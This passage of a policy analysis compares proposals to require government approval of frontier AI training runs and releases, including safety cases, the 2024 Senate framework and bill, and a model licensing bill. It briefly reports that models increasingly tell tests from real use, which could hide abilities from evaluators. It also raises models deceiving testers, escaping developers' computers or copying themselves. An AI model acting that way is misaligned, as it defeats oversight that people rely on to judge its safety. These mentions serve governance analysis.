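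Belfield would use a compute threshold that rises over time, so that only a few companies need to apply for training approval, each once or twice a year. Only developers that accept oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier run. Auditors might detect secret runs by sending coded challenges to random chips, because a chip busy with undeclared training would answer late. Regulators could require separate approval to release risky models, granted after independent tests.

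The paper gives no test for moving from one step to the next other than the general rise in risk, and it sets no deadline for the regulator to answer. The first step ended in the United States when Trump revoked Biden's executive order, six months before Belfield posted the paper.

Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already assess risks before such an expensive training run. This is fair for notification, but approval also makes the company wait. A company that rented 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each and left them idle for 90 days would lose $216 million, though it could avoid much of this loss by applying early or using the chips for other work.

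### The comparison with biology

In a single sentence, Belfield compares the approval of training runs with that of "certain high-risk biological experiments or rocket launches". He adds that regulators in those fields must be assured that the risk assessment was thorough and the risks are low, but he names no biological programme and does not discuss who decides or how. He mentions biology again only to note that some companies' AI safety levels follow laboratory biosafety levels. He instead takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as his institutional model and the nuclear power plant as his precedent for safety cases.

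The sentence accurately describes the few experiments that need permission under the select agent rules. But most American reviews of risky biology have only advised a funder, so the precedent for binding approval is narrower than the comparison suggests. Rocket launches are also easier to assess than training runs. American rules limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per launch, which engineers can estimate from the rocket's failure rate, its path and the population below.

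Reviewers of gain-of-function research face a problem more like an AI regulator's, since nobody knows for certain what an altered virus will do until someone makes it. The 2017 framework ran into trouble because it did not define the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Belfield does not draw on this, although his regulator would need a similar standard for a model's expected capabilities.

### A safety case for a run not yet begun

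In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that regulators in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries must approve a safety case before they license a company to build or operate a facility. The company chooses its own methods but has to convince reviewers that the system is safe, and the reviewers start by assuming it isn't. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for releasing a finished model and say that developers could also use safety cases to decide whether to begin a training run.

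| Part of the case | Release of a finished model, as sketched by Buhl and colleagues | A run not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A trillion-parameter model trained with 10^26 operations and open to anyone with a free account | The planned size, data and compute, and the people who may use the model before release |
| Objective | Less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more | The same limit, applied to theft, internal use and loss of control |
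| Argument | The model is too weak to cause such an event | The model will be too weak, or the safeguards will hold if it is not |
| Evidence | Test results, reports from outside testers, forecasts of later improvements | Small training runs, tests of earlier models, forecasts, security audits |

The developer's simplest argument is that the planned model will be too weak to do serious harm. Part of the necessary forecast is well established. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and researchers fit formulas like this one to the results of small training runs:

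loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate, including E, the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The developer then enters the planned N and D to get the expected loss.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that this forecasting method works even for tiny models if researchers tune them thoroughly. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. They could estimate the formula's constants reliably with 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but not with 4 or 16. However, a trillion-parameter model is about 3,700 times larger than their test model, and they warn that small errors compound in extrapolation. A regulator would therefore have to check how the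 developer ran its small experiments before trusting the forecast.

A forecast of loss is most useful when the planned model would be no stronger than an existing one. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. If a planned model would use the same data as a model that evaluators had already tested, and would only match its loss, the old test results should apply to it. This supports the exemption that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for models weaker than a safe one. But companies usually train frontier models to surpass existing ones, and no old test results apply to those runs.

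### Forecasting particular capabilities

A regulator cannot tell from the loss alone whether a model could help design a pathogen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that abrupt changes during training can cause forecasts of individual capabilities to fail even when the overall loss is predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, larger models got worse, fluctuated, showed no clear trend or improved suddenly. Sudden improvement is the most worrying pattern for a regulator because tests on small models may not reveal it in advance. The tasks were ordinary benchmarks, so the proportion may differ for dangerous abilities, but these results mean that a developer cannot assume a smooth trend.

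Forecasting methods are improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that outperformed a standard type of formula at predicting other models' scores, by 44% on average across 66 tasks. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a model will develop induction heads, a mechanism for continuing a pattern from earlier in a text. The researchers also measured the method's false alarm rate on training runs in which they had blocked induction heads from forming. The method needs signals from a run already under way, so it could not support a decision made before the run starts. It could support the checkpoint forecasts proposed in *Certified Safe* (2024), which might lead a regulator to pause a run.

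Forecasting the industry's progress may be easier than forecasting one run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted that by early 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the prediction was fairly close. However, the researchers based it on the release dates of earlier models, so it would have been the same whatever a particular company planned to train.

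*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a new model's benchmark scores and trials with older models to estimate how much the new model would help someone do harm. A developer using this method before training would also have to forecast the scores, which adds a second source of error.

The training plan may also leave out much of what determines the model's capabilities. Caputo (2025) writes that AI development was relatively predictable and visible to regulators because progress came mainly from larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra computation when people use the model. An approval based on the initial run would have to limit these later improvements or require a new application for them.

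### Relying on safeguards

A developer could argue instead that its safeguards will work even if the model is dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers write such a case before they develop the model, and finds that Google DeepMind appears to write its cases only after assessing a model's capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining evidence about models, security and governance when deciding whether a developer may go above a threshold. For a training run, the developer might promise to keep the parameters on isolated computers, bar its staff from using the model until evaluators have tested it, and stop training if a test reveals a listed capability.

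This argument depends less on forecasts, but companies may struggle to support it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A capable model might also defeat some safeguards itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. The developer would therefore still need to forecast whether the model could deceive its testers or escape from the developer's computers.

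Much of the evidence about security would be the same for every run, so a developer licence could cover it once. Approving each run separately is more useful for checking what changes between runs, such as the data, the size of the jump from earlier models and the points at which training must stop for tests.

Safety engineers dispute whether training should have its own safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers for calling a model safe because tests on the finished product found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. They also object to the "pretraining safety case" that Hilton, Buhl and colleagues propose in *Safety Cases*, because it separates decisions that affect one another. A regulator could meet this objection by approving one safety case before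 training and requiring the developer to update it after each test and before release.

Probably no one can yet write an adequate safety case. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could not yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still calls the methods nascent and leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes so fast. A regulator who read Belfield's rule strictly would then have to refuse every frontier run, since no current forecast could demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 10 million. A lenient regulator might only check that the company had filled in every part of the case.

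In a 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues suggested that regulators could first require safety cases without the power to block a model, learn to review them, and gain enforcement powers only if evidence showed that future models posed serious risks. Their proposal was about releasing models, but a trial of this kind would suit training plans too, because after each run the regulator could compare the developer's forecast with what the finished model could do.

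## The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework of 2024

Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, proposed that developers give notice before training a frontier model but need a licence only before releasing it. They set out the idea in a U.S. Senate letter (2024), sent on 16 April to the colleagues who were planning AI legislation. The bill that followed in December included a power for the government to block releases, but dropped both the licence and the notice requirement.

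### Four dangers and a two-part trigger

The framework attached to the letter covers only AI that helps someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators left disinformation, fraud, bias and privacy to other legislation, and they did not mention loss of control. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the Office of Senator Jack Reed described it as the first congressional framework devoted to extreme risks.

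The letter's evidence is mostly official warnings and early experiments. In one experiment, a language model gave instructions for a dirty bomb. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this information online, as Guha and colleagues also found for pandemic advice. But the senators argued that a single tool could gather the information and give it to people with no training.

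The rules would cover a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order, and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators wanted regular reviews of the compute threshold.

Because a model must meet both conditions, the framework would not cover a specialised biology model trained with less computing, which is an odd gap in a proposal about biological weapons. The framework did not keep the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's order had set for biological models. ESM3, a protein-design model announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the order's biological threshold but a hundredth of the framework's.

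### Notice before training, a licence before release

Developers would have to notify the overseer when developing a frontier model and before starting its training runs. They would also have to build in safeguards against the four dangers and meet security standards to prevent theft or leaks. The framework sets no notice period and gives the overseer no express power to stop a run, so it matches notification, the first of Belfield's steps, rather than the third.

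Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would also have to report large purchases or uses to the overseer and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. The overseer could compare these reports with developers' declarations to identify, for example, a customer renting tens of thousands of chips without having declared a training run. This check would be weaker for a company such as Google, which designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres.

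Before releasing a model, a developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four dangers were sufficient. Licences would be tiered, so that a low-risk model could be released as open source while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in limited form. This distinction is sensible because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.

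The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, pressed this point in its reply on 17 May 2024. Users can cheaply retrain a published model to remove its safety training, so MIRI wanted regulators to treat such a model as if it had none.

MIRI mainly asked for tests of what it called model autonomy, meaning harmful behaviour that no user intended, such as a model copying itself to another computer. A model could do this during training or internal use, so a licence at release would come too late. MIRI therefore asked for tests throughout development and for outside audits. It admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure the full range of a model's abilities. Still, the overseer would already know about each run before it began, so tests during training would have been a fairly small addition to the framework, but the senators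 did not add them.

### Four possible homes

The senators gave Congress four options for where to house the oversight body and did not rank them. Under every option, they wanted its staff to include AI scientists and engineers, as well as specialists in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and nuclear security. Other federal bodies could lend these specialists.

The framework's first option was an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Officials from nine departments and offices, led by the Treasury, sit on CFIUS and examine foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. They can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, and the President can block it. An AI version could draw on biologists at one department and weapons scientists at another without moving either group permanently. It would have more trouble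 finding AI engineers, since no member department has many to spare. No single department could control the committee for its own purposes, but every member would answer to the President, and disagreements among them could slow a decision.

The Commerce Department already had two of the necessary skills. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and tests, and its Bureau of Industry and Security issues export licences and investigates violations. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, lists the export regulations among the existing powers most useful for overseeing AI, though it concludes that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need a new law. Commerce has less expertise in biology and nuclear weapons. It also exists to promote American business, so it would have a reason to avoid delaying an American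 product.

A body within Commerce would also be exposed to changes of administration. NIST housed the AI Safety Institute, which began testing companies' models by agreement in 2024. The Trump administration was critical of the institute, according to *AI governance at a crossroads*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the voluntary tests continued. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites these tests to argue that no new legal power is needed, and warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later administrations. The warning applies to all four options, though least to an agency whose leaders the President could not easily remove.

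The Energy Department is the strongest candidate for testing models because it has supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience handling classified weapons information. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose it for this role in S. 2938, the bill they introduced in 2025. But the department also develops AI for science and defence, partly with the companies it would oversee. The Atomic Energy Commission is an unhappy precedent. It both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission.

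A new agency would have no older mission to protect and could hire for the work from the start. But it would take the longest to set up and would compete with the companies for the same engineers. Its independence would depend on who appointed its leaders, how long they served and who could dismiss them. The framework does not address these questions, and unlike the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, it has no rules against conflicts of interest.

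Congress could divide these tasks among several bodies. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, published by Brookings, proposes that a government body issue licences based on audits by approved outside firms, using standards from a neutral technical agency. This division would ease the trade-off between expertise and independence, but it would also create more points at which no institution might take responsibility.

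### The AI Safety Review Office

The four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. The bill would place oversight in the Department of Commerce but use staff from other departments, as an interagency committee would.

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
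| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Before training | Notice to the overseer, safeguards, security standards | Safeguards and security standards, with reports on both, but no notice of a run |
| Hardware | Sellers report large purchases or uses and vet customers | Data centre owners report location and ownership; sellers and cloud companies vet foreign customers |
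| Before release | Evaluation and a tiered licence | The developer's own test, then notice, after which the government may prohibit release |
| Overseer | Four options | An office in the Commerce Department |

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. An Under Secretary, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would run it. The Under Secretary would need experience in national security, but not in AI. Eight named federal bodies, including the Energy Department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for at least a year.

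The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. This would help the Office compete with AI companies for staff, but it would also make those employees easier to fire for an unwelcome finding. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemistry was not on the list, although the Under Secretary could add it. The bill authorised $50 million without specifying for how many years.

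Within a year of enactment, the Office would have had to issue its regulations, design the test for finished models and write standards for reducing the listed risks during development. Those standards could have covered the choice of training data, so a developer might have had to remove certain virology papers before a training run. The bill would have regulated how companies train models but would not have required them to announce individual runs.

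The trigger kept the 10^26-operation figure and added a third condition, that the model be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this condition would exclude a model that nobody outside the company could use yet, which is the kind the Office was meant to review. A court would probably avoid that reading because it would defeat the bill's purpose, but the wording makes it harder to apply the development standards to a company that never releases its model.

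The Secretary could not change the definition, only recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. MIRI had cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of eight in two years, and Congress might then ignore the recommendation.

### How the Office could refuse a model

A developer that wanted to release a covered model would run the Office's test itself and submit the results with a written notice. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), from the Office of Senator Angus King, called this a "take-home test". The Under Secretary could then open a review, which would have to end within 90 days of the notice's acceptance. The reviewers would score the results against a standard rubric and could demand further material.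 If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the listed kinds, the Under Secretary could prohibit its deployment.

The developer would be entitled to an explanation. It could submit new material for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit for each. The Secretary could overturn the decision, so the head of a department that promotes industry would have the final say within the government. No outside member would take part at any stage.

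The test would measure how far a model raised the risk above a baseline, defined as what a person could do without any covered frontier model. That baseline includes smaller models, so it rises as free models trained with less than 10^26 operations become more capable. A large model could then pass with abilities that would have made it fail a few years earlier. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what each new model adds, but it would let a danger build up gradually without any one model causing it.

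According to King's office, the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". No clause uses those words, but the bill creates the presumption by barring release only of models that the Under Secretary has prohibited. If the Office opened no review or missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill also does not clearly require the developer to wait for the 90 days to pass. The Secretary could set timelines by regulation, but without such a rule a company might publish its model's parameters the day after sending its notice, and a later prohibition could not retrieve them.

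Removing the tiers also made the decision cruder. The Under Secretary could prohibit deployment or allow it, but the bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary approve a model only for vetted customers. In practice, a company facing a prohibition might propose a narrower plan.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, twice the maximum for possessing a dangerous pathogen without registering it. The Under Secretary could also fine a company up to $1 million a day for breaking any part of the law, including the rules on development, security and reporting, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. However, the Office could prohibit only the release of a model, not a training run.

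### What happened to the bill

The framework's reception gave its sponsors little reason for optimism. The road map for AI legislation that the letter's recipients published in May 2024 mentioned existential risk only once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). IBM opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm instead. Liability is a poor substitute for licensing for the dangers on the senators' list, since the damage from a successful biological attack could exceed what any company can pay. Romney told Roll Call that passage that year was unlikely "because we move as slow as molasses".

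The senators introduced the bill 15 days before that Congress ended, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress. Romney left the Senate in January 2025. Congress Docket, a bill tracker, shows no action after the referral, and AGORA now lists the bill as defunct.

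Later bills reused parts of the design. S. 2938 has the same threshold as S. 5616 and closely follows its definitions of developer and deployment, the second of which excludes use inside the company. Hawley and Blumenthal made the maximum fine of $1 million a day a minimum but left out the power to prohibit a model. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill from July 2026, would again use the Commerce Department, placing a board inside NIST, and adds a period of government access before release. The board would develop tests and best practices, but it could not refuse a model either.

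Negotiations over another Senate draft revived the power to refuse. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would let the government block models and would override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable care. Like the 2024 bill, the draft would give the Commerce Department a role and let the government block models, but a general duty of care is broader than the 2024 bill's test for five kinds of weapon risk. Two weeks later, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

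### Biological weapons without biological review

The letter and the bill both reflect a fear of biological weapons throughout, but neither models its proposed institution on those that oversee biological research. The letter cites research on whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack, but it doesn't mention the federal boards and committees that review dangerous experiments. The only model it names is CFIUS, which reviews business deals. The bill includes biology as staff expertise, through the biotechnology specialists and the employee on loan from HHS.

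A biology panel reviews an experiment before it begins and weighs the danger against the expected benefit. The Office would have examined a finished model and judged whether its safeguards were adequate, with no provision for weighing benefits. Under the Risky Research Review Act, a missed deadline would ordinarily leave the project unfunded, whereas a missed deadline at the AI Safety Review Office would have allowed the model to proceed.

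S. 5616 provided for a clearer standard and more disclosure than the 2017 framework for enhanced pathogens, which relied on an undefined phrase and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge it. The bill required the Office to send Congress rubrics defining "sufficient" safeguards and to report each year how many models it had reviewed and with what result. Such provisions are common in American statutes, and nothing in the letter or the bill suggests that the sponsors had the pathogen reviews in mind.

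## The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024, a week before Senator Romney and his colleagues sent their letter on extreme AI risks. The Act, a complete draft law from the Washington advocacy group, would have required one permit to train a frontier model and another to release it. It was model legislation, which private drafters write in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce some or all of it. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a short forum post about the launch, quotes a Politico Pro report that the draft had no congressional sponsors.

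The Center was new and small when it published *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, which names a team of three and describes the group's aim as building the capacity to shut projects down. Its March 2024 page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, links the bill to one part of a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the bill section by section and quotes the most disputed clauses in full.

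### The agency

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, separate from any existing department. The President would nominate its Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz worried that these rules might be too harsh. They would keep many of the people who know most about how companies train frontier models out of senior posts, but the agency could still hire recent company engineers below that level.

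The proposed agency could hire faster than other agencies and offer 150% of base pay for many positions. A $160,000 salary would become $240,000, still far less than a frontier company pays an experienced researcher.

Applicants would pay fees, but the bill sets no amounts. Research, open-source and fast-track applications would be exempt, and small businesses would get support, so a few large companies would pay most of the fees. Raising $50 million a year from 40 full applications, for example, would require a fee of $1.25 million per application. That is about 1% of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, at the chip prices assumed earlier for the Blumenthal–Hawley bill.

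The agency would also have a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, welcomed giving a second official legal standing to challenge an Administrator who was not cautious enough. Robins also noted that confidentiality rules could hinder the deputy.

### Levels of concern

The bill sorts AI systems by how dangerous they might be. A low-concern system has no capability likely to pose a major security risk, and its developer would have no duties. At first, any system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations would count as low-concern. Any other system would be medium-concern unless it met the test for a higher tier.

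The bill's threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order. Meta released two Llama 3 models nine days after the Center published its bill, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, training the model with 8 billion parameters took about 7 × 10^23 operations, just under the threshold, and training the one with 70 billion took about 6 × 10^24, well over it.

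The developer of a medium-concern system would register its training plan in advance, stating who would train the system, where, for what purpose, and with what maximum amount of computing. It would then test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any specified benchmark, it would become high-concern, and the developer would have to report this and stop training. Mowshowitz found it strange that the registration also asks for the system's final benchmark scores, which nobody has before training.

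The bill would require permits for high-concern systems. A system belongs in this tier if it has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if it is "at or very near the frontier of AI development". Under the second test, the leading models would always need permits, however harmless they seemed, and an older model might drop out of the tier as others overtook it.

Both tests depend on what the system can do, so a company would have to guess its tier before training. A wrong guess could be expensive, because a registered run that crossed the 80% line would have to stop, and its chips might sit idle for 60 days while the company waited for a permit. A careful company would apply for a permit at the start. The benchmarks would also need to be replaced often, since ordinary models now do very well on many that were hard in early 2024.

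The bill places an "extremely high-concern" category above these tiers. The agency would have 12 months to define it and 30 months to write deployment rules for it. The bill lists factors those rules should consider, including whether developers have mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned (reliably pursues the goals its designers intended) and whether it is inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz concluded that no such system could pass for now, which would make this tier a ban in practice.

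### The permits

A high-concern system would need four kinds of permit, each with its own scoring criteria.

| Permit | What it covers | When a new one is needed | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | A substantial change or addition | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection from physical theft |
| Training | One particular system | New features that the original permit did not include | Intended capabilities, a theory predicting them, a compute budget, plans for surprises and for preventing escape |
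| Weights | Possession of one set of model parameters | A different set of parameters | Protection from theft, limits on access, how dangerous the parameters are |
| Deployment | One final version for a specific set of users | A substantial change to the model or its users | Evidence of alignment, monitoring and shutdown plans, risk of catastrophic misuse or self-replication |

The training permit is a full form of training approval, and the Center published the proposal five months before the date on Belfield's paper. The applicant must explain how it expects capabilities to develop, and must plan what to do if the forecast is wrong, up to halting the run and telling the government. This is a sensible way to deal with the weakness of capability forecasts, because a reviewer can judge whether a stopping plan is credible even when nobody can judge the forecast.

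The weights permit has no equivalent in the Senate proposals. It covers possession, so a company that trained a model and never released it would still need permission to keep it. This partly covers internal use, which the 2024 and 2025 Senate bills leave out. Read literally, the permit requirement would also apply to anyone who downloaded a high-concern open model.

The bill requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open-source systems as well as the risks, and forbids automatic decisions about them. Mowshowitz thought this made little difference. By his count, an open-source high-concern model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, because its developer could not trace it, shut it down or stop others from retraining it.

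### From filing to appeal

Under the bill, a company that wanted to use a new cluster of chips to train a model more capable than any on the market would apply for a hardware permit and a training permit, probably together. The agency would randomly assign three AI Judges, officials appointed by the Administrator, to review each application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges would aim to decide within 60 days.

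The judges would score the application against the agency's published criteria for that permit. They would also score the company's plans for insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its record in forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. They could approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions, or attach conditions such as outside audits, security tests that try to break into the company's systems, or a limit on computing power. The agency could also require insurance.

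The bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet its deadline. The company would then presumably have to wait, because training without a permit would be a crime. By contrast, S. 5616, the bill by Romney and his colleagues, would have let the developer go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Under the model bill, the company would later need a weights permit and a deployment permit for the finished model.

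A rejected company could appeal to a fixed board, which could review the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objected that this gives the company several chances when the greater danger is a wrongly granted permit. Random panels make the problem worse if companies can reapply. If two thirds of the judges in a large pool would refuse a plan, a random panel of three deciding by majority would still approve it about 26% of the time. A company that could apply three times, with a new panel each time, would have a 59% chance of getting its permit. Sending revised applications back to the original panel would remove most of this advantage.

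Plainly harmless systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. The list sorts systems by use, but a general model is no less capable when used to recommend films. Mowshowitz therefore wanted the fast track to depend mainly on capability. Robins also worried that training a powerful model for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, could give it broad abilities.

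The bill would make it a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a model after being refused a permit, knowingly break a permit's conditions or lie in an application. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company that expected to be refused would therefore risk a lighter sentence if it never applied. The bill would also make developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause, with limited exceptions, and publishing a model as open source would be no defence.

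### Emergency powers

The President could declare an emergency for up to a year if AI posed a risk to national security. Any extension would need Congress. During the emergency the government could:

- suspend permits and stop any work related to frontier AI
- require safety precautions
- seize model weights
- limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium

The bill would also let the Administrator take any other action consistent with its scheme that the Administrator considers necessary against an "imminent major security risk". Ignoring an emergency order would be a felony.

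The time limit is stricter than in the general law on national emergencies, under which a president can renew an emergency every year without a vote. It is much less clear how courts could check an emergency order. Mowshowitz describes no special court procedure for challenging one and names periodic elections as the democratic control. A company could presumably sue, arguing that there was no imminent risk or that the order went beyond the statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, mainly because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Under this bill Congress would have authorised the order, so an AI company would have a weaker case than the steel companies had. The company would also have to stop work while it sued, or risk prosecution.

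Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued in its announcement that private companies lack the right incentives to fully address the danger and that the government must be able to intervene quickly. Mowshowitz asked critics what they would want a president without such powers to do about an imminent threat. He suspected a president would act anyway, and thought it better to have a law for it. Some relevant powers already exist. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising for overseeing AI. But neither was written to stop a training run, and the second applies only to threats from abroad.

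This is a good argument for some emergency power, but it does not justify the open-ended final clause or a year-long moratorium without a vote. A shorter first period, with a quick hearing before a judge, would still let the government stop a dangerous training run overnight.

### The case against the agency

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would censor speech before publication. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats free speech as one of three main grounds for legal challenges to such laws, but concludes that effective regulation is possible with careful drafting.

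Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read. He pointed to the section on rulemaking. Major federal rules normally wait 60 days before taking effect so that Congress can review them, but the Administrator could skip the wait to contain a major security risk. If Congress strikes down a rule, existing law forbids the agency from issuing one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a rule would count as different if one material threshold or consequence changed by 20%. The agency could apparently replace a rejected threshold of 10^24 operations with a stricter one of 8 × 10^23. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, wanted this provision removed.

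Another clause would bar judges from setting aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion unless the agency had exceeded its authority or there was "clear and convincing evidence" that setting the rule aside would pose no major security risk. Such evidence would be close to impossible to produce for a technology this poorly understood. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* called the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet", because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but had to make formal findings before making them easier. The same reader counted at least 50 measures new to federal law and thought that trying so many at once created too many ways to fail.

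The bill concentrates power further by scoring companies on their reputation. The President chooses the Administrator, who writes the criteria and appoints the judges who apply them. Mowshowitz feared that officials could use the reputation factor to deny a permit to someone like Elon Musk or to shut out newcomers, a version of the objection that the 2023 proposals would protect incumbents. The Cato Institute (2026) has since argued more generally that an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. This bill does carry that risk, since a company could meet every technical requirement and still be refused. Guaranteeing a permit to any company that meets fixed requirements would reduce the risk, although Mowshowitz acknowledged that companies could find ways around fixed rules more easily.

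The bill's registration and monthly testing requirements start at 10^24 operations. A training run of that size would cost about $1.4 million at the same chip prices, so the requirements would apply to start-ups and some university groups. Mowshowitz thought this threshold too low. A House bill of July 2026, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), uses 10^26, although it also counts later substantial modifications. Registration is a fairly light burden, and existing systems would be exempt from the permits. The vaguer clauses would cause more trouble. The bill leaves unclear what counts as a new "feature", so a company that gave its chatbot a search tool might need another training permit. Read literally, the offence of "using" a frontier model without a permit could also apply to a customer.

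The Center's main defence was that the danger required strong measures. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), a page about that year's redraft, calls the new version "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. This defence explains why an agency might need broad powers, but it doesn't address the complaint that the 2024 text weakened the bodies that would normally check them. The redraft partly addresses that complaint by basing permits on independent private audits, which would take some of the judgement away from the government, but it keeps the emergency powers.

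### Resemblances to nuclear and biological rules

Neither the Center's announcements nor Mowshowitz's account of the bill's clauses names a biological, nuclear or drug law as the bill's model. But one commenter on *RTFB* compared the agency to the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and said both had killed most innovation in their fields. The commenter also complained that the bill had no plan for diplomacy, so developers in other countries could carry on without permits.

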